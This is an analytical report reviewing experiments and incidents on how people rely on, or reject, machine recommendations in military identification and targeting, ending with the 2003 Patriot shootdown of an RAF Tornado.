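The satellite benchmark offers more independent evidence. A typical site had about 1,100 images from the Landsat satellites alone. On questions that required a calculation, Claude Opus 5.5 reliably answered 62% without the image archive and 88% with it. GPT-6.1 Terra improved from 26% to 86% and took about a minute per question, too little time for a human analyst to open all the files. The archives had gaps and included cloudy and misaligned images, so the gain did not depend on clean data.

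Even when the air-defence software is jammed, its flag is better than none, provided the operator knows how weak it is. She should act on it by firing only if wrongly holding fire is more than 9.5 times as harmful as wrongly firing. When the software isn't jammed, that threshold is about 2 times.

### What tests of a particular system would have to show

An overall accuracy figure can hide poor performance in the cases where an operator needs a fallback. Suppose 10% of tracks are jammed. The air-defence software classifies 90% of the clear tracks correctly and about 70% of the jammed ones, so a test on all tracks would show 88% accuracy. An operator with a silent radio and a cluttered screen needs to know the 70% figure and, above all, the detection and false-flag rates behind it. Testers should report results separately for cases where users had little other information.

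Testers would also have to degrade the inputs deliberately. They could run the same tracks with and without jamming, remove one sensor at a time, use an outdated database, feed in a false signal, and add aircraft types that were absent from training. Zhang and colleagues' alteration of a single satellite is a good model because it keeps the correct answer the same and includes a harmless change for comparison. In each condition, testers should check whether answers displayed with 90% confidence are still correct about 90% of the time, how often the system reports that evidence is missing, and how often it does so needlessly. The results could go in the document of known failure modes that ARI proposes Congress require before the Pentagon awards a contract.

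A practical obstacle is that measuring the detection rate precisely takes many trials. If the software detects 30 of 50 hostile aircraft under jamming, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. With a false-flag rate of 30%, the likelihood ratio would then be between about 1.5 and 2.5. Testers would need another 50 hostile aircraft, real or simulated, for every further condition, so they will probably leave some conditions untested, as Ralston expected. In those conditions, the operator has no sound basis for assuming a likelihood ratio of 9.

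## Do people follow the machine more when they cannot check it?

An operator who doesn't know how much jamming has weakened the software still has to decide whether to follow its recommendation. In several experiments where people told enemies from friends with a machine's advice, they changed their answers more readily when they were unsure. But being unsure isn't quite the same as being unable to check, because a person can doubt her answer with all the evidence in front of her or feel certain with almost none.

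### A drone exercise with random advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) designed a task in which participants could not check the machine's recommendation. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four were marked with a tick, for enemies, and four with a tilde, for civilians. Participants then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had as long as they liked to recall which symbol it had carried.

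She answered "enemy" or "civilian" and rated her confidence from 0 to 100. A robot then gave its own identification, and she answered and rated her confidence again. Finally, she decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw. She did this twelve times and never learned whether she had been right. The robot agreed with her in half of the trials and disagreed in the rest, regardless of what the photograph had shown. Its advice therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it gave no information about the correct answer.

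In the first experiment, 135 undergraduates got 72.1% of their first answers right. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58.3% of their identifications, and accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than chance. They almost never changed their answers when it agreed, so accuracy over all twelve trials fell less, to roughly 63%. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen.

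If the students' first answers were as accurate in the trials with disagreement as in the others, the published averages imply that they abandoned about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. They had some sense of when they were wrong, but not enough to make up for the robot's bad advice.

Students who reversed an answer had been less confident in it, with an average rating of 49, compared with 66 for those who stood by their answer. Reversing did not make them surer, as their average confidence afterwards was 48. When the robot agreed, confidence rose by 16 points, although neither its agreement nor its disagreement was informative.

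The second experiment repeated the task online with 423 American adults and three on-screen robots: the humanoid from the first experiment, a camera-equipped machine that talked in the same way, and the same machine giving its identifications in a text box. Participants reversed 67.3% of their identifications when the robot disagreed. With the text box alone they reversed 65.1%, so a human-like manner added very little. This makes the result more relevant to an operator's console, where the advice is usually just a label. Participants who gave way were again less confident, at 50, than those who didn't, at 67.

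Accuracy in the second experiment fell from 65.0% to 41.3% when the robot disagreed, but these figures are slightly odd. If participants had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, about 45% would have been right afterwards. Holbrook and colleagues report that participants reversed right answers less often, which should have left more than 45% right. The figures are consistent only if the first answers in those trials were much more accurate than average. The robot's advice almost certainly did harm, but the size of the drop is less clear.

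### Were the participants wrong to follow it?

Participants in these experiments gave way to the robot in about two thirds of disagreements, and the paper doesn't report how many people did so at least once. UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a press release about the experiments, wrongly gives that figure as the share of people who let the robot change their minds, and describes the result as "an alarming display of excessive trust".

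Whether the trust was excessive depends on what the participants could have known. Any reliance on random advice counts as automation bias, but the participants did not know the advice was random. The robot said it could process this kind of image and that its software was separate from the program showing the photographs. In the first experiment it turned towards the pictures as if it were watching them, and it agreed with each participant's answer in the practice trial. It also warned them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. Participants could not infer from this warning that the robot was guessing, because good human observers make mistakes too.

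Participants in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at this task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Given that belief, it was reasonable to follow the robot whenever they were unsure, by the same rule the air-defence operator should use to weigh a flag. Those who saw a wider gap in the robot's favour also deferred to it more often. If the participants made a mistake, it was probably overestimating the robot, which the researchers had encouraged them to do.

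Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have inferred from the constant disagreement that the robot was faulty, but that would have been difficult. Somebody who is right 55% of the time disagrees with a perfect adviser in 45% of trials, or five or six times in twelve, and this robot disagreed six times. Only participants who knew they were right much more than 55% of the time had grounds for suspicion, and nobody told them how they were doing. An operator who seldom learns what a track was has the same difficulty.

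A more serious limit is that no participant could look at the photographs again, so the experiments don't show that people followed the robot more because they couldn't check. The difference in confidence suggests they did, but people with low confidence may simply be more likely to defer to others. The experiments also didn't include a human adviser, so participants might have deferred just as often to a person.

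The task was also far from real targeting, as its designers acknowledge. The participants were not soldiers, and they had no second sensor, colleague or commander to consult. They did seem to take the exercise seriously. When the robot disagreed with them, in both experiments they were more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" and spare someone than to change "civilian" to "enemy" and kill.

### Hiding part of the aircraft

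Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, came closer to varying what people could check. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They first did five untimed practice rounds and learned after each whether they had been right.

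Ten test rounds followed. In most of them, participants identified the object, saw an adviser's identification, and could then keep their answer or switch. In the others, there was no advice and the first answer stood. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. The researchers randomly varied these descriptions and whether the advice was right.

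The first five rounds were easier because enough of the aircraft was visible to identify it. In the last five, which were harder, one of the three features could be completely hidden. Participants then could not confirm the advice by looking, so these rounds are the closest case to fallback evidence in this group of experiments. The advice was no worse in the hard rounds than in the easy ones, so the two sets together come close to the controlled comparison that the mammography study lacked.

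Participants switched answers somewhat more often in the hard rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points when the adviser was an AI and 4.1 points when it was a human. They switched in 23% of all rounds with advice. The advice contradicted their first answer in about half of the rounds. If nearly all switches happened in those rounds, participants switched in roughly 46% of disagreements, and difficulty raised that rate by about 7 or 8 points.

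The similar effect for human advice suggests that people who can see less rely more on advice in general, and that this has little to do with a special deference to machines.

It is harder to say whether a few points is a large effect. Suppose someone believes the adviser is right 75% of the time, and is 80% sure of her own answer when she can see all three features but only 60% sure when one is hidden. When the adviser disagrees, she should keep her answer in every easy round and switch in every hard one. The participants hardly responded at all by that standard. But they averaged only 2.65 right answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so they probably couldn't make much use of the features and lost little when one was hidden.

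The comparison is also imperfect. The hard rounds allowed seven seconds instead of ten, and time pressure may itself affect reliance. They also always came last, when participants were more tired and more used to receiving advice. The survey described the adviser's testing as covering aircraft "under these conditions", which implied that it could cope with a hidden feature, an assurance that an air-defence operator under jamming does not have.

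### Confidence in oneself

Horowitz and Kahn used the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, since participants knew how they had done. Those who got all five practice rounds wrong switched on an AI's advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. This agrees with Holbrook and colleagues' result, but a practice score also measures skill, and people who keep getting the answer wrong ought to take more advice.

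The low scorers also followed the AI about equally often whether the survey described it as extensively tested or as still in testing, even though people who can't judge the aircraft for themselves have the most to gain from knowing how good the adviser is. The best scorers followed the tested AI about 20% of the time and the one still in testing about 16%. The pattern did not extend to a well-tested human analyst, whose advice people followed about 24% of the time whatever their own score.

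Low self-confidence can also persist when the machine is at fault. Horowitz and Kahn cite an experiment by Leah Chong and colleagues in which people often blamed themselves for poor results and kept relying on an AI that was performing badly. An operator without reliable feedback could easily do the same, because she cannot tell her own errors from the software's.

General knowledge of AI had a more complicated effect. Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI into one index. The estimated chance of switching on an AI's advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. They interpret this as aversion among novices, automation bias among people who know a little, and better judgement among those who know a lot. The switching rates alone can't support all of that, because half of the advice was right and a higher rate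 could mean more good switches as well as more bad ones. Their accuracy figures are better evidence. Among participants with low practice scores, accurate use of the AI's advice rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

### What the West Point figures count

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the main result, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds and civilians in 9.0%. Elsewhere the paper gives 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

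The two pairs of figures differ mostly because they have different denominators. The first pair measures errors as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right and this error was impossible. The second pair comes from a statistical model of only the easy rounds in which the AI was wrong, about half of the total.

The rate that matters for automation bias is how often wrong advice leads participants to abandon a right answer. Neither rate quite measures this, because the rounds with wrong advice include some in which the participant's first answer was already wrong and the AI's advice matched it. During practice, cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%. If their first answers in the test were right at the same rates, wrong advice led cadets to abandon about 11% of their right answers and civilians about 35%.

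| Switches from a right to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, easy rounds | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of switches | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of rounds with wrong AI advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Share of right first answers that met wrong AI advice (rough estimate) | 11% | 35% |

The last row is a rough estimate because the test rounds had a time limit and participants may have improved with practice. But on every measure, cadets made the error less than half as often as civilians.

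The reason is less clear. Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may have helped, and one result supports them. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians made almost no distinction. But cadets also switched less often than civilians when the adviser was human, so they may just have been firmer in their opinions. Cadets were also much better at the task, and although the model adjusts for practice scores, five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become far more common.

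The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. The 45% comes from 229 of the cadets' 516 easy rounds with AI advice. The AI was right in only about half of those rounds, around 260, so if all 229 were rejections of correct advice, the cadets rejected nearly 90% of the correct advice they received. That is hard to believe of people who scored 77% in practice. The count may include rounds in which a cadet's first answer was right, the AI agreed and the cadet kept it.

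Kahn and colleagues describe their analysis as covering only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But the cadets did about 1,180 easy rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of rounds, which implies roughly 520 easy rounds with advice. The 516 rounds analyzed must therefore be nearly all of these, whether or not the AI contradicted the cadets. The 45% figure mixes real rejections with ordinary agreement, so it shows very little about aversion. Kahn and colleagues do acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

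All of these error rates come from the easy rounds, which is the most important limit on applying them to fallback evidence. Kahn and colleagues left out the hard rounds because participants could not check the advice in them. The cadets' good result shows that they often kept a right answer when they could see that it was right. They might do no better than civilians when part of the aircraft is hidden.

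### Serving personnel

Cadets are not yet officers, and the largest recent study of people already in the military suggests a different answer. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract reproduced by security researcher Bruce Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, who did the work with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, also describes it in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026).

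In the study Shereshevsky describes, participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

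These participants were warier of the machine than of a human source when they had less detail, and more detail removed the difference. This seems to contradict the idea that people follow a machine more when they can't check it. But these participants could decline to approve a strike, whereas Holbrook and colleagues had told participants in the drone exercise that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths. Even so, the drone participants resisted the robot more when it recommended treating civilians as enemies. Both results are consistent with people demanding more from a machine when it recommends killing than when it recommends restraint. An operator who must either fire or risk losing her base can't safely default to restraint.

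The difference in approval rates also doesn't establish that the Israeli participants showed algorithm aversion, because they might not have done better by following the machine. If the system deserved less trust than an intelligence officer, approving fewer of its strikes was sensible. A reader commenting on Schneier's post adds that people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching, which seems a fair concern, particularly for a decision as sensitive as a strike that would kill civilians.

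*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. It used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a hypothetical system at once to see which ones affect people's judgements. The officers trusted AI more when it was used for non-lethal purposes, when it was more precise, when a human kept some control and when there was international oversight. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. The survey provides some evidence about officers' attitudes, but it concerned strategic decisions and did not test whether they follow wrong advice. People may state sensible conditions for trusting a machine and still accept its answer when they have little else to base a decision on.

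### What is measured and what is inferred

Researchers have measured how often people follow random advice in a task nobody can check, how often cadets follow wrong advice in a task they can check, and how much more often members of the public switch when a feature may be hidden. Only the last measurement compares different amounts of evidence, and it also changes the time limit and the order of the rounds. So we can only infer that people follow a machine more because they can't check it. The inference is plausible because low confidence went with more switching in the drone exercise and, less directly, in the nine-country survey, but the Israeli result is a reason for caution about lethal recommendations.

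In all three identification experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. An air-defence operator with a silent radio and a cluttered screen may see "hostile" before she has formed any opinion. With no answer of her own to defend, she might well follow the label more often than the participants did. Holbrook and colleagues list a period of deliberation before the advice as a possible way to reduce overtrust, which suggests that their own procedure may have reduced reliance by asking for an answer first.

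Some of the missing evidence may already exist, because the West Point cadets probably also completed about 500 hard rounds with AI advice. Those rounds would show how often they switched and whether they still distinguished a tested AI from an untested one, and so whether their better judgement persists when they can't check the answer.

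## Why do users stop checking, or ignore a good recommendation?

The participants in the drone exercise could not look at the photographs again. An air-defence operator can often check the label against another source, such as the civil flight schedule, but she may act on it without checking.

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka suggested three reasons why automated advice can replace the search for information. People save effort by taking the machine's answer, they regard the machine as an expert, and they feel less responsible for a task they share with it. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 report by Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes their explanation.

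### A flight simulator with perfect gauges

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

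The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong directions for another six. Skitka had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). (Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but her averages give 59%.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

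Yet the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If they had behaved the same way with an aid that failed on more than about a fifth of events, it would have done more harm than good.

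The gauges were in plain view, and the students had time to check them. Events occurred about every 40 seconds, and the unaided students noticed nearly all of the six critical ones while doing the joystick task about as well as the aided students. The aided students did not find the work any easier. They therefore seem unlikely to have neglected the gauges to save attention for something else, although busier operators may well do so.

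The students did not think the aid was infallible either. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who agreed that it let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). This fits the idea that people share responsibility with a machine, but the students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining what they had just done.

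Skitka also writes that students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, which she finds somewhat contradictory. But her table lists how often students thought the aid had failed, and this correlates negatively with their errors. Taken literally, this means students who noticed or expected more failures made fewer errors, which isn't contradictory.

### Did they fail to look, or look and disbelieve?

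A student who follows a wrong direction from the computer may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and decided that the computer was more likely to be right. To separate these explanations, Skitka gave other students written scenarios that showed them what both the gauge and the computer indicated.

In one scenario, 70 students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke in an airliner. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario. Across the versions, the computer and the gauges were each right 90%, 80% or 50% of the time, and the nearest airport was close or far.

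The students averaged 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). Most followed whichever source was more reliable. Some leaned one way, and the most common scores correspond to choosing either the computer or the gauges in about 12 of the 18 versions. In a scenario about an overheating car, 69 other students averaged −0.01.

Skitka's conclusion that the students in the simulator had not checked the gauges before acting is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The simulator study recorded button presses but not eye movements. The students with the written scenarios had no joystick to handle and knew each source's exact reliability. Someone who weighs two percentages correctly on paper might still trust the computer too much in flight, even after checking the gauges.

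Simply telling people to check had little effect. In another of Skitka's simulator experiments, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Those who were told they could verify the aid's directions made an average of 3.84 commission errors out of six. Those who were told they must verify every direction made 3.31, but the difference was not statistically reliable. A third group, which also heard an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, made 2.59. Adding the word "Verify" to each direction on the screen made no difference, nor did adding a second crew member. None of these measures reduced omission errors.

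Parasuraman and Manzey review such experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and attribute both kinds of error largely to attention. Complacency, their term for monitoring a machine less closely than one should, appears mainly when other tasks compete for the user's attention. They argue that automation bias depends on a similar shift of attention from the raw data to other tasks. Experts are susceptible to both complacency and automation bias.

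They also explain how the habit grows. While the machine works, a user who doesn't check suffers no harm, so she checks less. A failure can reverse this, but only if she learns of it. An air-defence operator who rarely finds out what a track really was may keep checking less.

Parasuraman and Manzey report that in some experiments, people opened the displays that contradicted a wrong diagnosis and followed the diagnosis anyway, which complicates Skitka's conclusion. They may have looked at the numbers without taking them in. If so, a log showing that an operator opened the flight schedule does not prove that she used it.

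### What a check costs

An operator who skips a check may be making a sensible choice, because some checks hardly ever find a mistake.

In the earlier example, the software flagged 140 of 1,000 aircraft as hostile. Suppose checking a track takes three steps of five seconds each: opening the schedule, finding the route and comparing the times. Suppose also a check always gives the right answer.

| | Flagged aircraft | Unflagged aircraft |
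|---|---|---|
| Number of aircraft | 140 | 860 |
| Wrong labels | 95 | 5 |
| Time to check them all | 35 minutes | 3 hours 35 minutes |
| Time per mistake found | 22 seconds | 43 minutes |

Checking the flags is worthwhile if she has the time. Checking everything else is much harder to justify, even though a missed attacker could destroy the base. Her first 100 checks would take 25 minutes, and she would more likely than not find nothing wrong. This helps explain why she might stop, and why users in many experiments miss what the machine has missed.

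Cutting the check to a single step would reduce the checking time per missed attacker from 43 minutes to 14. Fifteen seconds is also a quarter of the minute she has for an urgent track, and she may have several at once.

A plan usually takes longer to check than a label because the user has to come up with alternatives to compare it with. Dzindolet and colleagues cite an experiment by Charles Layton and others in which pilots given a poor route by an automated planner explored fewer alternatives than pilots given no suggestion. An officer with a recommended strike plan is in a similar position. He can quickly confirm that the plan breaks no rule, but to find out whether a better one exists, he has to do much of the planning himself.

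### Time pressure in strike planning

*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009) tested whether people turn to a machine more when time is short. The participants, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had to assign Tomahawk cruise missiles to missions. Each missile needed the right warhead and navigation equipment, and there were not enough missiles for every mission. Participants could match them by hand or ask the software for a complete plan. The software's plan always met the fixed requirements but was usually not the best one available.

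The researchers analysed data from 16 people, each of whom did the task twice. In the low-pressure version, they had five minutes. The high-pressure version began the same way, but after three and a half minutes new orders reversed the missions' priorities, leaving them 90 seconds to plan again.

Participants used the software more in the high-pressure version. Boussemart and colleagues grouped them by how often they called it (never, once, or at least twice) and found that pressure doubled the odds of being in a higher group. With so few participants, the true increase in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 242%. Neither overall performance nor the sequences of actions participants used to solve the problem differed significantly between the versions.

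The shortage of time may not have caused the extra calls. The new orders also gave participants a second planning problem, so someone who used the software once per problem would have called it twice. A cleaner test would have given both groups the new orders and varied only the time left. Participants who called the software also didn't necessarily accept its plan unchecked, since they could edit it afterwards.

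In interviews, several participants said they realised afterwards that they should have used the software when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Others refused to use an unfamiliar algorithm that the researchers had described as suboptimal, usually because they believed they could do better by hand. The change of orders seemed to affect this second group most. The best score in the high-pressure version came from a participant who considered the software good enough, asked it for a new plan, and then reassigned two missiles.

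Time pressure may improve results when the machine is reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises a study by Rice and Keller (2009) in which operators with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to follow its advice and did as well as or better than the aid alone. With an unreliable aid, following the advice would presumably have made their results worse. Extra time therefore helps only if users spend it on evidence that can improve on the machine's answer.

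### Looking for soldiers in the undergrowth

Dzindolet and colleagues studied a task closer to combat identification. In one experiment, students viewed about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army base in Oklahoma, for about three quarters of a second each. About half of the slides showed a soldier in some degree of camouflage. An aid then displayed "present" or "absent", and the students gave their own answer in their own time. They knew their aid was right about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on their group.

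Dzindolet and colleagues measured error by combining the students' answers with their confidence in those answers. The error rate was 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, and the pattern was the same at all three levels of accuracy. The researchers conclude that the students were more likely to over-use the aid than to under-use it.

The two rates do not establish over-use, because anyone who uses an aid will tend to do worse when it is wrong. Suppose a student is right 80% of the time alone and her aid is right 90% of the time. She does better by always following the aid than by always ignoring it, but all her errors then occur when the aid is wrong. By this measure, her over-use would be as high as possible.

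Error counts suggest instead that students with the best aid, which was right 90% of the time, followed it too little. If the figures can be treated as ordinary error rates and were about the same in all three groups, these students made about 144 errors per 1,000 slides, 117 when the aid was right and 27 when it was wrong. The aid alone would have made 100. Students with the 60% aid would have made about 186 errors, far fewer than the aid's 400, so they evidently did not follow it blindly.

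The more worrying result is that the aid's accuracy made so little difference, even though the students knew how accurate it was. The researchers had told them early on, and suggest that repeated feedback might have had more effect.

*Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) examines a device that replies either "friend" or "unknown". As shown earlier, how often "unknown" means a friend depends on how reliably friendly units answer. Wang and colleagues told some participants in a simulated combat task how reliable the "unknown" reply was and left others to work it out. Those who were told relied on the reply more appropriately, which is a more encouraging result than Dzindolet and colleagues'.

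### Refusing a better machine

In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley use "disuse" to mean neglecting automation that would have helped. The term covers algorithm aversion and cases in which the user never switches the machine on.

In another experiment with the same kind of slides, Dzindolet and colleagues showed students the aid's answer only after they had given their own. After 200 slides, some students learned how many errors they and the aid had made. All the students then chose whether their own answers or the aid's would count on ten randomly chosen slides, earning 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Among students who had learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81% still chose their own answers. In a related experiment, 67% of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

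Dzindolet and colleagues think that whether people answered before or after seeing the aid's answer explains why they over-used the aid in one study and rejected it in the other. Someone who has already decided on an answer does not need the machine's answer as a shortcut. But participants in the drone exercise also answered first, and they still deferred to the robot in about two thirds of disagreements.

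The kind of choice may matter more. The drone participants could follow the robot on one photograph and overrule it on the next, whereas these students had to hand over all ten answers or none. The stakes were also small. If a student made errors on 20% of slides and the aid on 10%, relying on her own answers would mean one fewer correct answer in ten, which would cost her 50 cents on average. Some students might willingly pay that to be judged on their own work. In one of the experiments, nearly a quarter justified their choice by writing that they trusted themselves more than the aid.

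Users may also ignore a good recommendation because they have seen the system fail. Dzindolet and colleagues describe the "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore alarms that have been false before. In the air-defence example, where two thirds of flags are false, there is nearly a one in three chance that an operator's first three flags will all be false. She might reasonably suspect that the software is broken, but if she switches it off, she loses a tool that catches most hostile aircraft. In experiments, telling people an alarm's true reliability has reduced the effect.

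People sometimes keep using a machine after it fails, though. John Lee and Neville Moray had participants run a simulated orange-juice plant for two hours a day over three days, with each part under manual or automatic control. One part failed periodically. Dzindolet and colleagues report that participants rarely switched that part between manual and automatic control, even after failures. Some preferred manual control throughout, and others preferred the automation. People's initial preferences may therefore matter more than any single failure.

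Soldiers have also left automation unused in the field. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Brewer, Baker and colleagues observed crews operating armed robotic vehicles alongside a crewed vehicle in live-fire gunnery and tactical exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Despite substantial training, the crews did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the new technology. Their trust in it was low to moderate.

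It is less clear that the crews were wrong. They often achieved qualifying gunnery scores, and Brewer and colleagues note that the technology was new to the crews and still at an early stage. To show that they would have done better with more automation, somebody would have to compare the two ways of working on the same exercise. Still, a crew that never practises with a system will have little idea when to trust it if smoke or jamming leaves them with nothing else.

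### Stated trust and actual use

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, a report from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested whether trust determines use. They studied 17 Army aviators who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours. If it did, commanders could find the people who over-use or neglect a system by asking them how much they trust it.

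The aviators completed four trials of about five minutes on a simulator. In each, they had to monitor gauges, handle communications, track a target and manage resources at the same time. They could turn on automation for any of these tasks, either unprompted or by accepting a prompt that appeared when performance on a task dropped. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. The aviators rated their general trust in automation beforehand and their trust in this system after each trial.

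The type of task predicted how much the aviators used the automation, but neither rating did. In the 68 trials, aviators handed over resource management unprompted in 59 and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and gauge monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they were busier. Their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they followed prompts and 15.9 when they did not.

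This may have been sensible, because an overloaded aviator has more to gain from help. Performance was about one point higher for every additional 10% of the time that the automation was on. However, the aviators chose when to use it, so it may not have caused the whole improvement. The automation did not make the work feel easier, possibly because the aviators kept watching what it did.

The aviators used the 70% and the 90% automation about equally, but the West Point cadets followed a well-tested adviser nearly twice as often as one still in testing. The cadets had read a description of the adviser, while the aviators had only five busy minutes to notice the difference between 70% and 90%. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both good enough.

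The report's conclusion that trust and use were unrelated is too strong for a sample of 17 people. At that size, a simple correlation would have to be nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. The automation also performed whole tasks, and letting it do so is not quite the same as believing a label such as "hostile". But the gap between attitude and behaviour is large enough to make questionnaires a poor way of finding out who has stopped checking. A unit would learn more by occasionally inserting a wrong label in training and recording who notices.

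## What happened in operations where the machine supplied most of the evidence?

After a real engagement, unlike after a training exercise, investigators have to reconstruct what the system displayed, what else the people using it could see, and why they acted as they did. Investigators have done this thoroughly for a Patriot battery in 2003 and for the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988. The public record is much less detailed for a Soviet missile alarm in 1983, Israel's targeting systems in Gaza, and an American strike on an Iranian school in 2026.

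Most of these cases are well known because the outcome was terrible. They can show how people come to depend on a machine, but not how often that dependence ends well, because a crew's correct decision not to fire on an aircraft doesn't lead to an inquiry.

### A Patriot battery without its communications equipment

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF Board of Inquiry, which had access to the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

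The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. A symbol on their radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic friend-or-foe query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The Board found that they had complied with their rules for self-defence.

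The Patriot crew was in almost the same position as the air-defence operator in the earlier examples, with a hostile label, a silent aircraft and a minute to choose. Radio silence gave the operator independent evidence that raised the probability of an attack, but the missing friend-or-foe reply told the Patriot crew very little because the software had already used it. Patriot recognises hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a friend-or-foe reply. According to the Board, an encrypted reply from the Tornado would have prevented the "missile" classification. A crew member who treated the symbol and the silence as separate signs of an attack would therefore have counted the missing reply twice.

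The Tornado's silence was also weaker evidence than it seemed. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, so no friendly aircraft could have identified itself to the battery that way. The battery's equipment for the encrypted Mode 4 was working, but the Tornado's was not, even though it had passed a ground check before engine start. The Board thought a power failure was the most likely explanation and found that some such failures might not trigger a cockpit warning.

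The Board concluded that the missing Mode 1 codes had made the accident more likely. The codes might not have saved this aircraft, though, because if the power failure disabled the whole transponder, the Tornado could not have replied in Mode 1 either.

With better communications, the crew might have recognised the Tornado by other means. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The Board thought this picture would have made them more likely to identify the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. It also suspected that the poor links had made it harder for the battery to obtain the Mode 1 codes.

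The Board attributed the misclassification itself to the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. These covered the many types available worldwide and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. This explanation is more convincing than FlightGlobal's, which blamed the battery's isolation. A data link would have given the crew a reason to doubt the symbol, but it would not have corrected the criteria.

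The Board wanted much tighter criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. If friendly aircraft far outnumbered real missiles, most missile symbols could have been false, like most of the flags in the earlier air-defence example. The crew could not have worked this out, because their training had focused on generic threats rather than Iraqi ones and had not taught them to identify false alarms.

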